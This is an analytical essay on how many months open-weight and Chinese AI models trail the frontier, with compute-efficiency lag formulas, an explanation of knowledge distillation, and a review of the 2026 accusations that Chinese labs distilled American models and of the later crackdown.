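There is less evidence for 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads all open-weight models on the Progress Index, so any open model from Mistral must be at least three months behind on that measure. If Mistral has kept pace with the frontier since 2025, it is still seven or eight months behind. scaling01 left Europe out of the July comparison, arguing that it has the money and talent but has shown no serious interest in competing.

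### Models that the public cannot use

All these lags start from the day outsiders could use the leading model, but its developer had it earlier. In an example from scaling01, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 as part of its Project Glasswing, but its employees had access from 24 February. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161. Fable 5, which scores 160, came out on 9 June. So Anthropic's staff may have been using a model about as strong as Fable 5 three and a half months before Fable 5 was available.

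K3.1 Pro arrived almost five months after Fable 5, but more than eight months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough because it mixes two indices, and scaling01 warns that the February version may not have been the model Anthropic later described.

Followers also have models before they release them, so the lag should be increased only by how much longer the leader waits than the follower does. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month, and suspected in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models because the law on cyber and weapons-related capabilities was unclear. Epoch AI likewise expects its estimate to be on the low side, because it can score only models with enough public results.

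The public lag is the right measure for a firm choosing which model to buy, because it can't buy the unreleased model, but the longer lag may matter more to a rival laboratory or a foreign government.

### Long tasks

Followers tend to do worse on long and unfamiliar work than their scores on well-known benchmarks suggest. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests. CAISI found that it scored 75% on the public SWE-Bench Verified, close to GPT-5.5's 81%. On PortBench, the private test of rewriting whole programs in another language, it scored 42% to GPT-5.5's 78%, and it also did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Because PortBench is both private and more demanding, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the length of the task and how much from Z.ai having trained for the public test.

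The number of successful attempts gives a clearer view of reliability. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports ten runs of K3 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack once, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten. All three would get the same mark on a test that required only one success.

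If K3's true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, it would need about 11 attempts to have the 70% chance of success that the best model has in one. That might be acceptable where failures matter little and success is easy to recognise, but not for a process that has to work the first time. But one success in ten attempts is very little data, so K3's true rate could be several times higher or lower.

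The same seems to hold for cyber tasks more widely. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that open models lag a bit further behind on longer tasks. Scores can also hide how many tokens a model needs to achieve them. K3's benchmark results all come from its maximum effort setting, and thezvi notes that K3 typically used many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on similar tests.

### Models that run on one graphics card

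Very few people can run Kimi K3 at home, although anyone can download it. Its 2.8 trillion parameters need 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, and a high-end consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes.

Models small enough for such a card are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that they matched the performance of frontier models within a year. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B, which fits on one card in compressed form, came out in March 2025 and scored 130.7 on ECI. That is just above the 130.0 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. Gemma's score is very uncertain, though, and could plausibly be anywhere from 124 to 133.

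Epoch AI's estimate is more than a year old, and the lag may have changed since. But people who need to run a model on their own machine, for privacy or to work offline, should probably plan on being closer to a year behind than three months.

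## Why can followers catch up within months?

To match a new model, a follower needs to know how to build it and have enough compute. Much of that knowledge spreads within months, and the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls several-fold every year. Followers can also take a shortcut by training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, but this is only one of several ways to catch up.

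### Proof that something is possible

OpenAI's o1 showed rivals that reasoning models were possible, though OpenAI explained little about how it worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the effect of knowing that something is possible to the four-minute mile. The best-documented example comes from biology. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. DeepMind published its training methods only on the day RoseTTAFold came out, but the team already knew that the problem was solvable and knew the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's architecture. That knowledge got the team most of the way to matching AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure from a protein-prediction contest, against AlphaFold 2's 90%, and used roughly half the compute.

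Reasoning models spread even faster. Epoch AI passes on a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's method about two weeks after OpenAI announced the model. If that is true, most of the lag between o1 and its rivals was time spent training and testing a product.

A new training run might take three months even for a company that already knows exactly what to do, which sets a rough minimum on the time needed to catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out only 64 days after a closed model reached its level on Raschka's measure, so Moonshot had probably started work on it before that closed model was public.

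### Papers, staff and suppliers

Some of the most valuable ideas in AI were public from the start. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) estimates how much various inventions reduced the compute needed to train language models up to 2023. Two changes made up 88% of the gains it could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. Researchers published both, so any follower could use them.

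Papers help the leaders too. DeepSeek has published several efficient methods, and Epoch AI points out that the big companies still follow the academic literature.

Staff who change jobs also carry knowledge between leaders and followers, in both directions. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral, for example, but many more people move from universities, which have little compute, to companies that have a lot. The leaders can also pay more, with junior research scientists earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. So job changes may well help the leaders more than the followers.

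The way followers use compute also suggests that leaks don't give them a finished recipe. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would hardly need to do if they already knew what worked.

Suppliers may do more than staff to help followers catch up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better training data. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including training environments, and one supplier, Surge AI, has had over $1 billion in revenue. Followers that buy the same data later, at a discount, get much of the same improvement.

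It is unclear how much Chinese developers rely on this. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 podcast with Brand, Lambert recalled that the Chinese labs they visited in April seemed to use surprisingly little outside data. By July he was hearing about new data companies in China and labs that wanted to buy from them. Brand warned that the labs might not have told them everything in April.

### What a rival gains from open release

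A capability spreads most completely when its developer releases the model's weights openly. A rival that downloads them can run the model, study its architecture and train it further without paying for the original training run. The developer cannot take the weights back. If the developer also publishes a technical report, the rival learns which methods worked and can skip some failed experiments.

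The rival still rarely gets the training data, and the largest models are awkward to modify. Brand said just loading Kimi K3 would take a whole server of Nvidia's B300 chips. But Lambert thought companies could train K3 further until it matched the best closed models in many specialised fields.

Few companies have a direct financial reason to give a model away. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert considers Nvidia the clearest exception, because people who build on open models buy its chips. Other companies can use a good open model to win users and influence quickly without a sales force. Moonshot and Z.ai can publish their weights and still sell subscriptions, since most customers would rather pay for a cheap service than run the model themselves. Alibaba's small open models attract developers to its cloud business.

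Imitation and politics have also contributed. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek's R1, and President Xi Jinping committed China to openness in a July 2026 speech.

The main reason to stop is cost. It now takes billions of dollars to compete near the frontier, and a company that earns its money by selling access to a model gives away its product by publishing it. Two large companies have recently kept their best models closed:

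- Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that open-source AI was "the path forward". In October 2026, Meta released its strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, as closed models. A few days later it published the weights of a weaker one, Muse Spark Open, which Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks is an older model with extra safety training. Its licence requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to make a separate agreement with Meta. The licence also covers the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether others may safely train on them.
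- Alibaba has kept its best models closed for much of the time since mid-2024. In July 2026 it said that its next big model would be open, but in November it launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights, as Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported.

Alibaba's decision has probably done other developers little harm so far. Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, while K3.1, which anyone can download, scored 67.2. It would matter much more if Moonshot and the other Chinese developers also stopped. If they had already done so, the best open model in early December would probably have been Amazon's Ergo, and open models would have lagged by 177 days instead of 93, even with no change in anyone's technical ability.

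### How fast the compute requirement falls

A follower with less compute than the leader can still catch up, because the compute needed to reach any fixed capability keeps falling. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. Meta trained each of three Llama families with a single recipe, so k could be estimated by comparing models of different sizes within each family. The estimates averaged 0.168. The calculated b for frontier models rose by 0.297 a year, which improves capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. So each year, a developer could reach the same capability with about a sixth of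 the compute needed the year before.

This estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three Llama families gave different values of k. The full range is from no improvement to a 50-fold fall each year.

Other estimates vary widely too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply a fall of three- to fourfold a year. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), measured the cost of running models rather than the cost of training them. It found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year, and that better algorithms accounted for about a threefold drop.

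Epoch AI's best guess is that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range of two- to 50-fold. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which used models from 2023 to 2025 to track the least compute any developer had needed to reach each level of capability. The median result was a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gave 60-fold.

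MIRI's measure is the closest to what a follower cares about, which is how cheaply someone can reach a capability level that others have already reached. But it relies on benchmark scores, so it will exaggerate the savings if newer, smaller models were trained more heavily for the tests. Around tenfold seems a reasonable middle estimate, though the true figure could plausibly be threefold or 30-fold.

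### The model of Pilz, Heim and Brown

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why these savings spread old capabilities without necessarily ending the leader's advantage. Together, better algorithms and cheaper chips let more developers afford a given capability (the access effect) and let every developer build a better model with the same budget (the performance effect). The largest spender also benefits from the performance effect, so it reaches each new capability first.

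Suppose the leader can use 100 units of compute to build a model, the follower can use 10, and the compute needed for a fixed capability falls tenfold a year. In January 2026, the leader builds a model that takes all 100 units. By January 2027, the same capability takes only 10 units, so the follower can build it. But the leader's 100 units now do as much as 1,000 did a year earlier, so the follower can't match the leader's new model until January 2028 and stays one year behind.

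More generally, if the leader has r times as much compute as the follower and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, the lag in years is

L = ln r / ln g

The table shows the lag for several values of r and g.

| Annual fall in required compute | Leader has 3 times the compute | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (low end of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*) | 12 months | 25 months | 33 months |
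| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 7 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 6 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| 16-fold (MIRI, median) | 5 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI, weighted average) | 3 months | 7 months | 9 months |

The lag is not very sensitive to the compute ratio, because the formula uses the ratio's logarithm. If compute requirements fall tenfold a year and the leader goes from 10 to 20 times the follower's compute, the lag grows by less than four months.

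This simple version assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the efficiency gains at once and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Relaxing these assumptions can move the lag either way:

- If the follower's compute grows by a factor of h each year, and the leader's grows equally fast, the lag becomes ln r / (ln g + ln h). Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. If both companies' compute grew that fast and requirements fell tenfold a year, a follower with a tenth of the compute would be 7.5 months behind instead of 12.
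- If the leader keeps its improvements secret, the follower has to wait for them to leak. With constant budgets, a three-month delay simply adds three months to the lag.
- Some improvements save more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew with the amount of compute, so a small developer gains less from the same invention and will be further behind than the formula predicts. Their experiments were tiny by current standards, though, and they had to extrapolate a long way to reach the scale of real models.

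The value of a lead also depends on the task. Pilz and colleagues point out that once models do a job almost perfectly, as they did when reading handwritten digits in the early 2000s, further improvement is worth little and followers catch up in practice. But in financial trading or a lawsuit, being slightly better than the opponent can be worth a lot. And when a small improvement makes a new use possible, the leader may have that market to itself until the cost falls.

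### Comparison with older industries

Industrial secrets leaked quickly long before AI. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and they generally knew in detail how it worked within about a year.

DeepSeek took only four months to put a competitor to o1-preview on the market, less time than the firms Mansfield studied typically took to learn how a rival's product worked. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, and information could have leaked earlier. AI still seems faster than most industries. One likely reason is that rivals can test a new model over the internet the day it comes out.

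*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports much longer delays, of 3.3 years for scientific ideas to spread between firms and 4.8 years for technology. It measured these delays through citations, which appear only after someone has built on an idea and published the result, so they are weak evidence of how soon a rival first understands it.

### Why the gap has not widened

Followers are closer to the frontier than the simple model predicts. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. At that ratio, the table gives a lag of seven to 25 months, but Epoch AI put the average lag for open models in early 2026 at only four to six months.

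R1 is even harder to explain by falling compute requirements alone. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with 4 × 10^24 operations, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. For R1 to follow o1 by only 130 days, requirements would have to fall more than 600-fold a year, about ten times the highest estimate in the table. DeepSeek more likely benefited from a single large invention, reasoning training, which OpenAI had just shown to work. The guess for o1 could also be wrong, and R1 may not have matched o1 as well on other tasks.

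The general mismatch looks smaller with the figures from Ho and colleagues. In their model, a tenfold compute advantage adds k ln 10, or about 0.39 units of capability. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, partly because developers kept adding compute. At that rate, the follower would be about eight months behind. Using the k of each Llama family separately gives six to ten months, which just reaches the upper end of what Epoch AI observed.

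The same figures suggest that if the leaders' advantage doubled from 10 times to 20 times, the lag would grow by only two and a half months, which existing measurements might not detect. It also isn't clear that the overall advantage has grown much. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute has widened, though not dramatically, and guesses with low confidence that the gap in total compute has stayed about the same. This makes the stable lag less puzzling, but why it is so short still needs explaining.

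Lambert had expected the gap to grow, and in July 2026 he and Brand offered several explanations for why it hadn't. The main one is that Chinese companies seem to get more out of each dollar. Lambert imagined a next-generation model that costs Anthropic $10 billion and Moonshot only $4 billion, but he wasn't sure what would explain the difference. Salaries or other costs might be lower, or the researchers might be better trained for this kind of work. A Moonshot engineer suggested to him that catching up is cheaper than pushing the frontier.

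Brand stressed how focused the Chinese teams they visited were. The teams had two or three hundred researchers, mostly in their mid-twenties, who all wanted to make one model very good and had few side projects. They also had few customers to serve, which leaves more compute for research. Both visitors thought that Chinese developers had much more compute than when they trained their previous models, thanks to domestic chips and to foreign ones obtained despite export controls.

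These are mostly impressions from visits and conversations, but they could explain much of the short lag. If the leader's real advantage in research compute is threefold instead of tenfold, and the compute required falls tenfold each year, the lag is just under six months. Distillation could have a similar effect. The shortage of customers probably explains less than it seems to, because AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, not on serving users, according to Epoch AI.

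### Where Lambert expects the leaders to pull ahead

Despite this record, Lambert expects the best closed models to pull clearly ahead in some areas. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he predicts that open models will keep pace on well-established benchmarks and win more of the market for repetitive, automated tasks. He expects closed models to dominate where one person keeps bringing new problems, as an office worker does with an AI assistant.

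The most useful training material is becoming harder to copy. Developers could learn a lot about coding from public software, but much of the knowledge used in law and healthcare is not on the public web. Interconnects also notes that a rival could once learn directly from a model's answers, but much of the value now lies in the training environments and the instructions that place a model in them. A company can easily hide both.

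Customers give closed developers another advantage. When people use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex at work, their reactions show the developer where the model fails, and the developer may be able to train directly on that feedback. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed developers can dominate. The Chinese companies have few users, which currently frees up compute but would become a weakness if training on feedback works.

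The evidence so far is mixed. Lambert predicted that closed models would make leaps during 2026 that open models were unlikely to match, but by July he said the overall gap seemed to be narrowing. However, the poor results of K3 in hard mathematics and GLM-5.2 in rewriting whole programs fit his view that the lag will vary more between tasks.

Lambert thinks the overall gap will eventually depend on money. In mid-2026 he expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into funding difficulties as soon as the end of the year, and the effect on their models to show three to nine months later. If the difficulties begin in December, their models should start to fall further behind between March and September 2027.

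## How much of the catching up comes from distillation?

Distillation probably saves Chinese developers a few months, but nobody has measured the effect well. The available estimates rely on an executive's guess and rough comparisons of compute. The first real test, a crackdown by American companies in late 2026, overlapped with new limits on chips, so its effect is hard to isolate.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It is controversial when a company distills a rival's model against the rival's terms of service.

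### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the standard method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They worked with models that sort images and sounds into classes, but the same mathematics applies to a language model choosing its next token. The model gives each possible token i a raw score z_i and converts the scores into probabilities:

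p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

Suppose someone asks the teacher for the capital of Australia, and it gives Canberra 95%, Sydney 4% and Lisbon almost nothing. The correct answer alone would teach the student only "Canberra". The probabilities also show how the teacher relates these words, since Sydney is a much more natural mistake than Lisbon. Raising the temperature makes the small probabilities larger, so the student learns more from them.

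The student trains to minimise

Loss = −α T² Σ_i p_i ln q_i − (1 − α) ln q_c

Here p_i and q_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, and q_c is the probability that the student gives to the correct answer c at the normal temperature. The first term is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The second rewards the student for giving the correct answer a high probability, and α sets the balance between them. The factor T² compensates for the first term's smaller effect on training at higher temperatures.

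Hinton and colleagues showed how much a student model can learn from a teacher's probabilities in an experiment with handwritten digits. They removed every 3 from the student's training examples, so it learned about 3s only from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for other digits. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

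### Learning from text alone

A rival can't use this method on most closed models, because it needs the teacher's probabilities for every possible token and the service returns little more than text. What the rival can do is collect the teacher's answers and train the student to predict them, exactly as if a person had written them:

Loss = −Σ_t ln q(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

where x is the prompt and y_t is the answer's t-th token. Epoch AI considers it inaccurate to call this distillation at all, though nearly everyone does.

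The two methods are closely related. If the rival could ask the same question an unlimited number of times, the average loss would equal the first term of Hinton's formula at T = 1 and α = 1. In practice it gets one or a few answers to each question, and most just contain "Canberra", so it needs many more examples to learn the same information from text.

A rival can also use a closed model to train its own model without imitating the closed model's answers. It can have the closed model grade its model's work or write new practice tasks, then train its model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good grade. The rival's model isn't limited to the closed model's answers, so it could in principle become better than the closed model at those tasks.

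### From imitating style to copying skills

Early attempts to copy closed models by training on their outputs worked badly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the trained models had mainly learned to sound like ChatGPT. On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, they closed little or none of the gap unless the imitation data heavily covered that kind of task. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers of open models would do better to improve the underlying model than to imitate closed ones.

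DeepSeek got much better results in January 2025. It used its reasoning model R1 to produce about 800,000 examples, most of which included the model's step-by-step reasoning, and trained several smaller models on them. Epoch AI lists the scores of four students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
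| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME is an American mathematics competition, MATH is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it is larger than the table suggests.

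The 7B student scored nearly as well as its teacher on MATH but about a third lower on GPQA, which depends more on knowledge. Epoch AI has similarly observed that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of facts.

DeepSeek also tried to train the 32B model to reason using reinforcement learning alone. That version scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version, so distillation worked far better for a small model. But DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the frontier would require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

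Unlike in 2023, the students started from better base models, the teacher wrote out its reasoning, and there was far more data. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, 27 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. Mathematics also suits distillation because a developer can check the teacher's final answers and discard the wrong ones.

The teacher's written reasoning seems to be especially valuable. Anthropic trained students on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that a student that saw the full reasoning scored 80.4%, while one that saw only summaries scored 71.8%. The second student failed 44% more of the problems. R1's students had the full reasoning because DeepSeek owned the teacher, so their scores show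 what distillation can do under favourable conditions.

Epoch AI's estimate of how much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. Models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute than ordinary models to reach the same GPQA score, and at least hundreds of times less to reach the same MATH score. Broader evidence suggests a more modest saving. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included some distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but other improvements in its training also contributed. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

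It also argues that distillation probably can't explain all of a follower's reasoning ability. A model usually has to learn from its own trial and error to work well in many settings, so the follower still has to build training environments and pay for reinforcement learning.

### The accusations of 2026

American complaints began with R1, when OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, called the evidence substantial. During R1's peer review at Nature later that year, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model's training data included AI-written text from the web.

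Anthropic published the first detailed figures in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In June it made a similar accusation against Alibaba. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank on technology and national security, summarises that accusation in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

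| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Alleged targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, marking of answers for reinforcement learning |

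The largest single figure came in September, when Anthropic named seven Chinese companies and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba campaign, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

The size of these campaigns varies widely among Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens each. Nathan Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long, it got only about a billion tokens, roughly a quarter of what it takes to distill R1. That would have been useful, especially for grading answers, but it could hardly account for a whole frontier model.

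In September, American security agencies went further than Anthropic. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data.

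Parts of the agencies' case are hard to accept as written. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither model existed then. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so only later versions of DeepSeek's models could have learned from it. The agencies' list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gave away.

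The accusation against Moonshot matters most for the current lag, because its Kimi models have led the open-weight field since July. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3. That is enough time to improve the final stages of training, but a model as large as K3 must have been well under way before Fable 5 appeared. If the allegation is true, it helps explain why K3 did so well at coding and agent work, but it explains much less about the base model.

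All the counts come from the accusers, and SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's. The counts also don't show how many of the exchanges were used for training. The agencies report, for example, that MiniMax used Claude Code to write its own internal software, which makes its programmers faster but doesn't by itself copy anything into a model. However, Anthropic found that the prompts were repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. This behavior is hard to explain except as distillation, so some almost certainly happened on a large scale.

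### How many months is it worth?

The only published estimate in months comes from Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Chhabra, speaking at the Aspen Security Forum in July, put the American lead at six to nine months on average and said it could have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled. By his estimate, distillation may have shortened the lead by three to 12 months.

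Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate because it wants tighter export controls and loses business to cheaper rivals. Chhabra's numbers may also be imprecise. Chhabra spoke of closing accounts linked to distillation at a rate of millions a week, but according to 许, Anthropic reported in October that it had banned tens of thousands. The two figures may not measure the same thing.

A calculation from compute gives a similar answer. In the previous section's simple model, the lag is ln r / ln g years, where r is the leader's compute advantage and g is the annual fall in required compute. Suppose distillation makes the follower's compute go d times as far. The lag becomes ln(r/d) / ln g, so distillation saves

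ln d / ln g years.

The size of the leader's compute advantage drops out, as long as it is larger than d. The table gives the saving in months.

| Annual fall in required compute | Distillation doubles effective compute | Triples it | Multiplies it by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 8 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 6-fold | 5 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
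| 16-fold | 3 months | 5 months | 7 months |

Epoch AI estimates that distillation multiplies effective compute "several times" and that the compute required for a given capability falls tenfold a year. Together, these estimates imply that distillation accounts for about six to eight months of catching up. The midpoint of Chhabra's range, 7.5 months, would require distillation to multiply effective compute by about four, which is plausible.

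These figures may be too high. The table assumes constant budgets. If both companies' compute also grows fourfold a year, a tripling of effective compute saves less than four months instead of six. The figures may also count the same gain twice, because some of the cheap models used to estimate g were probably trained on stronger models' outputs. And much of the saving applies to skills that are easy to copy, such as mathematics, while the lag on unfamiliar work depends on things that distillation transfers poorly.

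The history of the gap is only weak evidence against a large effect from distillation. SCSP, reading approximate values off a chart of Epoch AI's capability index, finds that the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about nine by November 2025. The alleged distillation campaigns continued and spread to more companies during 2025, so the gap should have kept shrinking if distillation were the main influence on it. But American progress could have sped up for other reasons. SCSP doesn't estimate the effect of distillation in months. It acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and warns that benchmark data alone can't separate them from gains due to distillation.

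The leading Chinese companies arguably no longer depend on distillation. They have strong base models, they spend heavily on their own experiments and they have learned to run large-scale reinforcement learning. *America First*, an essay written after Moonshot published K3's weights, also notes that American laboratories have adopted several Chinese techniques. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which stays at 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times larger. Such companies might lose only a little by giving up distillation.

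The evidence suggests that distillation saves a few months, and probably less than a year. It probably saves more time for a company like MiniMax, which allegedly harvested a great deal of model output, than for DeepSeek.

### What would happen if American companies slowed down?

Some researchers want American companies to slow down, or "pace" the frontier, to leave more time for safety work. The usual objection is that China would catch up. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), published on the forum LessWrong on 1 December, points out that today's lag doesn't show whether that would happen. The gap that matters is the one there would be if American companies slowed down, and its size depends on where Chinese capabilities come from.

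They divide these into homegrown capabilities, which come from domestic compute, talent and data, and US-derived capabilities, which come from smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, returning staff, and the help Chinese researchers get from American models in their daily work. They single out distillation because it may have a large effect and is comparatively easy to stop.

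To see why the division matters, suppose the American frontier is eight points ahead on Epoch AI's index and normally rises by 14 points a year, which is close to the recent figures. Suppose American companies then halve their pace to seven points a year.

- If all Chinese progress is homegrown, it continues at 14 points a year. The gap shrinks by seven points a year, and China draws level after about 14 months and then moves ahead.
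- If half is homegrown, Chinese companies gain seven points a year from their own work and can still copy whatever the public American models do better. They slowly close the gap, but copying brings in less and less as they get closer, and they don't overtake.
- If none is homegrown, they can approach the best public American model and go no further.

So even complete dependence wouldn't preserve a lead over public models if the leaders stopped. It would only prevent the followers from passing them.

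The categories also don't separate the parts of Chinese progress that depend on continued American progress from the parts that don't, a distinction that would be more useful for judging a slowdown. A smuggled chip counts as US-derived, but it works just as well when American research slows down. Distillation and daily help from American models stop improving when the models do.

*America First* takes the argument furthest, suggesting that if Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing the public American models might slow everyone without a treaty. American companies could also preserve their lead by improving their models internally while releasing new capabilities more slowly. The essay acknowledges that this is speculation based on thin evidence, and proposes testing it with a new statistic, the share of each foreign release that derives from the public capabilities of American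 models. Nobody has a good way to calculate that share yet.

Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion by another route in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Parrack argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times China's compute, not a few months of research. A leader that slows down still has its chips, and could later use them to run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. In the simple compute model, where compute requirements fall tenfold a year, a ninefold advantage gives a lead of about 11 months without distillation. American companies could therefore expect to rebuild much of a lead that they let shrink. This depends on the compute advantage surviving the slowdown, and Parrack considers objections including that export controls might fail and that China might pool its compute when the United States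 can't.

### The crackdown of late 2026

If distillation helps Chinese models catch up by many months, cutting it off should make them fall behind. American companies have now tried to do this. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. To achieve this, the company turned away trillions of tokens of traffic, according to 许, and gave up meaningful revenue. OpenAI has also tightened its defences.

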